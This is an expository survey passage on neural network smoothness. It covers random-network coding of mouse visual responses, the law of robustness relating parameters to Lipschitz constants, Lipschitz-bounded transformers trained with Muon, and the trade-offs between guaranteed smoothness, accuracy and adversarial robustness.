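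Simple decoders can sometimes read rough codes too. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (Bauer, Keup and colleagues, 2026) studies random networks of neurons that are either on or off. In these networks, even a tiny difference between two inputs lowers the similarity of their responses by a fixed amount Δ, and larger differences lower it further, but only gradually. If a linear readout is trained on one isolated input, its output for a near copy of that input is 1 − Δ times the trained output. If Δ is 0.3, the output falls to 70% of its trained value but keeps its sign, so a two-way classification stays the same.

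After about 4,000 training images, such a readout distinguished cars from planes with 80% accuracy. A feedforward network whose readout the researchers had tuned to avoid overfitting did equally well, so roughness neither reduced nor improved accuracy in this task. Bauer and colleagues also reproduced the mouse spectrum by adjusting the strength of the recurrent connections relative to the input. A rough network can therefore produce such a spectrum, but the match doesn't show that the mouse code is rough.

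A linear decoder may also benefit from very large populations. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, examined how well such a decoder could distinguish line orientations between 43 and 47 degrees from mouse V1 activity. In one mouse, their fit implies that doubling the number of neurons raises the information by about 43%, with no upper limit. In Tatsukawa and Teramae's model, input noise sets a limit. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation leaves out the limit on how much information the eye supplies. They also studied the spectrum of the noise, not of the average responses, so their result doesn't show whether the code is smooth.

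### Measuring smoothness directly

An experiment could test smoothness without using the spectrum by recording a mouse's responses to pairs of images that differ by smaller and smaller amounts along one dimension. If the code is smooth, halving an already very small difference should reduce the squared distance between the average responses to a quarter. In a rough code with α = 2, the squared distance should fall to a half, and in Bauer and colleagues' on–off networks it should hardly change. The researchers would need many repeats, and could multiply the response difference from one set of repeats by the difference from another so that independent noise averages out.

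Researchers could use the same recordings to compare how well two decoders and the mouse itself tell very similar images apart. One decoder would be a linear readout trained on widely spaced images, and the other would be fitted to the noise. If the code were rough but the linear readout and the mouse both did as well as the fitted decoder, roughness would not make the code unreadable in practice.

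Experiments on artificial networks could test whether saving energy or smoothness explains the exponent. One group of networks would train with noise and a penalty on total activity, and another with the same noise and a penalty on responses to small input changes. Both would learn to reconstruct inputs of one, four and eight dimensions. If saving energy is sufficient, the first group's exponents should settle near the thresholds of 3, 1.5 and 1.25. If only the second group's exponents do, smoothness would be the better explanation. Testing both groups on adversarial perturbations at equal accuracy would then show whether a higher exponent itself protects a network or only accompanies the training that does.

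## What smoothness costs in parameters and accuracy

Making a network smoother can require more parameters or reduce its accuracy. The size of these effects depends on whether the network fits the noise in its training data. It also depends on whether someone has to prove that the network is smooth everywhere, or only needs it to be smooth on the inputs it receives.

### The law of robustness

Suppose the labels in a training set are 1 and −1, and a random 10% of them are wrong. The best prediction for a new input is then 0.8 or −0.8, and its mean squared error, 0.36, is the noise level σ². A network can get below this error on the training set only if its outputs follow the individual wrong labels.

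Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that following them smoothly takes many parameters. Take n training examples in d dimensions and a network with p parameters. If the network's training error is below σ² by an amount ε, its Lipschitz constant is very probably at least about

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting n examples without regard to smoothness takes only about n parameters, just as solving n equations generally takes n unknowns. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd.

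MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. The table leaves out the factor ε/σ and assumes inputs of length about 1.

| Parameters | Lipschitz constant of at least about |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 470,000 | 10 |
| 4.7 million | 3.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry. If d-dimensional data have this property, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. For example, each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions is typically about 1/28 in size. A function that outputs ten times the first coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 10, but its output is typically about 0.36 in size.

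A function with a constant of 10 can't output both 1 and −1 often. It outputs one of the two labels on at most about e^(−d/L²) of inputs, which is 0.0004 here. If the function is chosen before the labels are drawn at random, roughly half the examples carry that rarer label, so the probability that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²), or e^(−470,400), again ignoring constants.

A network can represent many functions, so the probability that at least one fits is higher than for a single function. If it can represent N functions with a constant of at most 10, that probability is at most N × e^(−470,400). For a fit to be likely, N has to be about e^(470,400) or more. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent, so it needs about 470,000 parameters, as in the table.

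Bubeck and Sellke also show that the trade-off can't be much worse than this. A function can store the d coordinates and the label of each of n training examples, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. It outputs each label at its stored point and falls to zero at a distance of 1, forming a bump around the point. Random points in many dimensions are nearly always more than 1 apart, so the bumps don't interfere and the Lipschitz constant stays small. Projecting the data from 784 dimensions onto 78 cuts the storage to about a tenth, but it also shrinks the distances by a factor of about 3.2, so the bumps have to be steeper by the same factor.

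### What the law assumes

The law does not apply without label noise, because the correct function may itself be smooth and a small network may be able to represent it. It also does not apply if training stops once the network's error reaches the noise level.

The law also assumes that the weights are not extremely large. The number of distinguishable functions grows with the range of each weight, so one enormous weight can replace many ordinary ones. Bubeck and Sellke prove that this limit is necessary for networks with three or more layers. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the bound, which depends mainly on the small network's size.

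The figures in the table illustrate how the Lipschitz constant scales with network size, but they are not proven values for MNIST. In the version of the theorem for a finite set of functions, the stated constants reduce the bound by a factor of at least 100 for Gaussian data. Even with 60,000 parameters, the guaranteed minimum would be below 0.3.

Real images also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of the effective dimension that are slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. They compare their law with earlier experiments on MNIST networks trained to resist attacks, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Under the law, a network would need 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. This is much closer to the experimental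 results than the 60,000 parameters suggested by the number of training examples alone, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

For ImageNet, "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" assumes an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels and predicts that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so the paper suggests that robust ImageNet classifiers may not exist yet simply because the networks are too small. With the estimated dimension of 40, however, nd is only about 560 million, which is within the range of those networks. The right dimension to use also depends on how widely the data are spread. In the theorem, a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 behaves like a 4,000-dimensional sphere of radius 1, which would restore the larger prediction.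 The law can't explain why ImageNet classifiers lack robustness until someone settles which dimension applies.

### Bounds for any data

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption about how the data are distributed and require only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The data may then vary mostly along one direction, in which case a fairly smooth function can take very different values on different inputs. The bound therefore no longer depends on the dimension and becomes ε√(n/p), ignoring constants and logarithms. For MNIST with 470,000 parameters, √(n/p) is about 0.36, compared with 10 under isoperimetry.

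The weaker bound does not rule out that some data need only about n parameters. Wu and colleagues support this possibility by pointing out that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, although nd is about 154 million. But an effective dimension of about 20 would explain this equally well, because 50,000 × 20 is a million.

They also prove that any function that fits noisy data to ε below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about ε × n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. As in the packing argument, the points are crowded together, but here label noise ensures that some close neighbours need different outputs.

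The proof compares training error with error on new data. No function can have an average squared error below σ² on new data, so if a function's training error is ε below σ², its two errors differ by at least ε. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, this difference is very probably no larger than about L/n^(1/d), so L must be at least about ε × n^(1/d).

With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 39 in three dimensions, 3.0 in ten and 1.01 in 784. The constants in the proof reduce the guarantee further, by a factor of nearly 900 in ten dimensions. So the bound matters for very large datasets in few dimensions, but hardly at all for images unless their effective dimension is very low.

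Wu and colleagues call this a curse of big data and suggest using fewer examples or adding input dimensions when robustness matters. That advice makes sense only for a network that will always fit the noise. A network that averages over wrong labels can reduce its error with more examples without becoming steeper.

### Classifiers and their average margin

A Lipschitz constant describes a classifier poorly because the scale of the classifier's scores is arbitrary. Dividing every score by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller, but each input keeps its label and its margin. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the constant with class stability, the margin averaged over inputs.

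Suppose the data satisfy isoperimetry and the set of possible classifiers is finite. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in the set achieves on new data, its average margin is at most about √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger, ignoring constants. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, n is the number of training examples, and d is the input dimension. For MNIST images scaled to length 1, the limit is 0.036 when p is 60,000 and 0.1 when p is 470,000. An average margin near 1 requires a p of about 47 million.

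Every network on a digital computer belongs to a finite set. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so it adds about 11 to the logarithm of the set's size, while a one-bit weight adds 0.69. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to one bit therefore cuts the ceiling on the average margin to a quarter, if the number of weights stays the same. The theorem doesn't show that margins shrink by this much, because a network's average margin may be well below the ceiling.

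The result is weaker for weights that vary continuously. Von Berg and colleagues give an upper bound on the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This average is at most the average margin, so the average margin could be larger than their bound.

They also trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. They estimated each margin by increasing the size of an attack until the network's label changed. Average margins rose with width and then levelled off, and convolutional networks showed a similar rise. Wider networks also classified new images better. The trend agrees with the theorem but doesn't test the predicted dependence on nd. The widest fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 had roughly 36 million parameters, well below nd, which is 154 million. The estimated margins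 may also be too high, because an attack can miss the nearest boundary.

Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why large language models generalise, since these models have enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly. But the theorem applies only to models that do fit it that closely. The 145-million-parameter baseline in Newhouse and colleagues' experiments trained on 700 million tokens and ended with a prediction loss of 3.28 on held-out text, about the same as choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. It had fewer parameters than training tokens and a high loss, so it probably hadn't fitted the noise in its training data, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

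### Whether the law extends to attacks on new inputs

The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization, which means keeping the error low on new inputs that an attacker has altered. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question with proofs and leaves experiments to future work.

An attack of length ρ changes the output by at most Lρ. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the mean squared training error is 0.09 and attacks have a length of 0.1. If L is 1, attacks on the training examples can raise the error to at most (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16. The error on attacked new inputs is at least 0.25 on average, so the network is less robust on new inputs than on its training examples. If L is 2, the bound on the training error under attack rises to (0.3 + 0.2)² = 0.25, and this argument no longer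 guarantees a gap.

More and colleagues use such gaps to derive another lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant. When they consider only functions with small average squared error under attack, the bound depends on the length of the attack. In the example above, this bound approaches 2 regardless of the number of training examples.

Wu and colleagues' bound covers every function that fits below the noise level, including these functions, so this doesn't mean they can be smoother than others. The argument can't prove anything stronger because the guaranteed gap disappears at a value of 2. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the work doesn't establish that larger networks resist attacks on new inputs better.

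### Transformers with an enforced constant

Newhouse and colleagues measured how guaranteed smoothness affects performance by training transformers that could not exceed a chosen Lipschitz constant. Capping the weights isn't enough, because a residual connection can double the difference between two inputs even if its block never enlarges it. They therefore replaced the sum of the block's input and output with a weighted average, giving the input a weight of (N − 1)/N and the output a weight of 1/N in a network of N layers. They also divided the attention scores by the dimension of the vectors being compared, instead of its square root, and removed layer normalisation.

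They then limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step. One method, spectral normalisation, divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, which shrinks all directions equally. Another, spectral soft capping, applies a polynomial that shrinks the largest singular values and leaves small ones nearly unchanged.

The training algorithm matters because a single large update could break the limit. The researchers used Muon, whose updates have a known maximum norm. If each step adds at most η to a matrix's norm w and weight decay removes a fraction λη of w, growth stops when w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ. Weight decay of 0.1 therefore caps the norm at 10. AdamW, a more common algorithm, has no such limit, and it gave a worse trade-off between smoothness and prediction loss.

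The table shows results for 145-million-parameter models on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary baseline) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

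The bounds use a norm that adjusts for the size of each matrix. The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 tokens for the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a bound too large to guarantee anything useful. The comparison includes no model with a bound between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy improves as the bound loosens.

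Small Lipschitz constants hurt performance much less on an easier task. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The weight limits also made training stable, which is a practical benefit even when the Lipschitz bound is useless. The modified 145-million-parameter model diverged without them.

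### When the proof costs more than the smoothness

Newhouse and colleagues limited every layer separately, which rules out many functions that are smooth as a whole. The poor accuracy of the model with a bound of 10 therefore doesn't show that accurate language models need a larger constant.

For example, the absolute value function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it by sending x to one hidden unit and −x to another, then adding the results. Each of the two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2. This overestimates the Lipschitz constant because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens. Chaining ten such networks still gives |x|, but the product of the norms rises to 1,024. If each matrix's norm is limited to 1, a single such network can compute at most |x|/2.

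*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter bound that excludes pairs of opposite units. The bound is exactly 1 for one such network and for any chain of them.

How the network is built also matters. A standard way of approximating x² adds up zigzag functions, each twice as steep as the last. The usual network for one zigzag step has a norm product of about 8.5, so ten consecutive steps have a product of about 2 billion, even though the slope of x² is at most 2 between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues rescale every zigzag to have a slope of 1 and compensate by giving it a larger weight in the sum. Their bound then stays below 4 however accurate the approximation becomes.

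This result extends to other smooth target functions. A ReLU network of fixed width can approximate such a function as closely as desired if it is made deep enough, without raising the bound on its Lipschitz constant. The target must have more than about d/2 + 1 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs. This condition is mild for a few inputs and gets stricter as d grows. Ten inputs require more than 6 derivatives, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would require more than 393.

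Shi and colleagues then estimate such functions from noisy data by adding a penalty on their bound to the training error. As the sample grows, the error on new data falls at the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a function of four variables with four derivatives, 1,000 times as much data reduces the squared error about 100-fold, while the expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded. In their numerical studies, the penalised networks were less sensitive than unpenalised ones and predicted about as accurately.

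These results are consistent with the law of robustness, which applies to networks that memorise the noise in their training data. Those networks need many extra parameters to be smooth. The penalised network averages out the noise to estimate the smooth function underneath, so it can be smooth with few extra parameters and little loss of accuracy.

### A small guaranteed constant or low sensitivity on real inputs

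The law concerns a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be somewhere real inputs never occur. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all its noisy examples while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. For example, a function could have a bump of height 1 and radius 0.5 around each of 60,000 points in a 784-dimensional ball of radius 1, and be flat everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant would be 2, but the bumps would cover at most about one part in 10²³¹ of the ball, so measuring its sensitivity at random new inputs would almost certainly give zero.

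The evidence doesn't show that networks need a small guaranteed Lipschitz constant to be accurate on ordinary inputs. The ordinary transformer in Newhouse and colleagues' comparison has no finite bound, yet it predicts text far better than the model with a bound of 10. Accurate networks don't need to resist perturbations chosen to fool them either, since the standard CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench is accurate on unchanged images but misclassifies every image under attack. Low sensitivity to random changes near real images is more likely to matter. It correlated with better generalisation in Novak and colleagues' experiments, though they didn't show that good generalisation requires it.

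To resist attacks, a network needs low sensitivity in every direction around real inputs. Newhouse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks that both classified about 45% of unchanged images correctly. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.2 for one and 7,619 for the other. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger. The two were also trained with different algorithms, so the bound may not account for the whole difference. Adversarial training improves resistance without any global bound, which suggests that resistance depends on behaviour near real inputs.

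A proof is necessary only to rule out attacks that nobody has tried, and it can be limited to the neighbourhood of each input, as it is for the small RobustBench network with a proven robust accuracy. That network misclassifies more than half of unchanged images, so even this local guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy.
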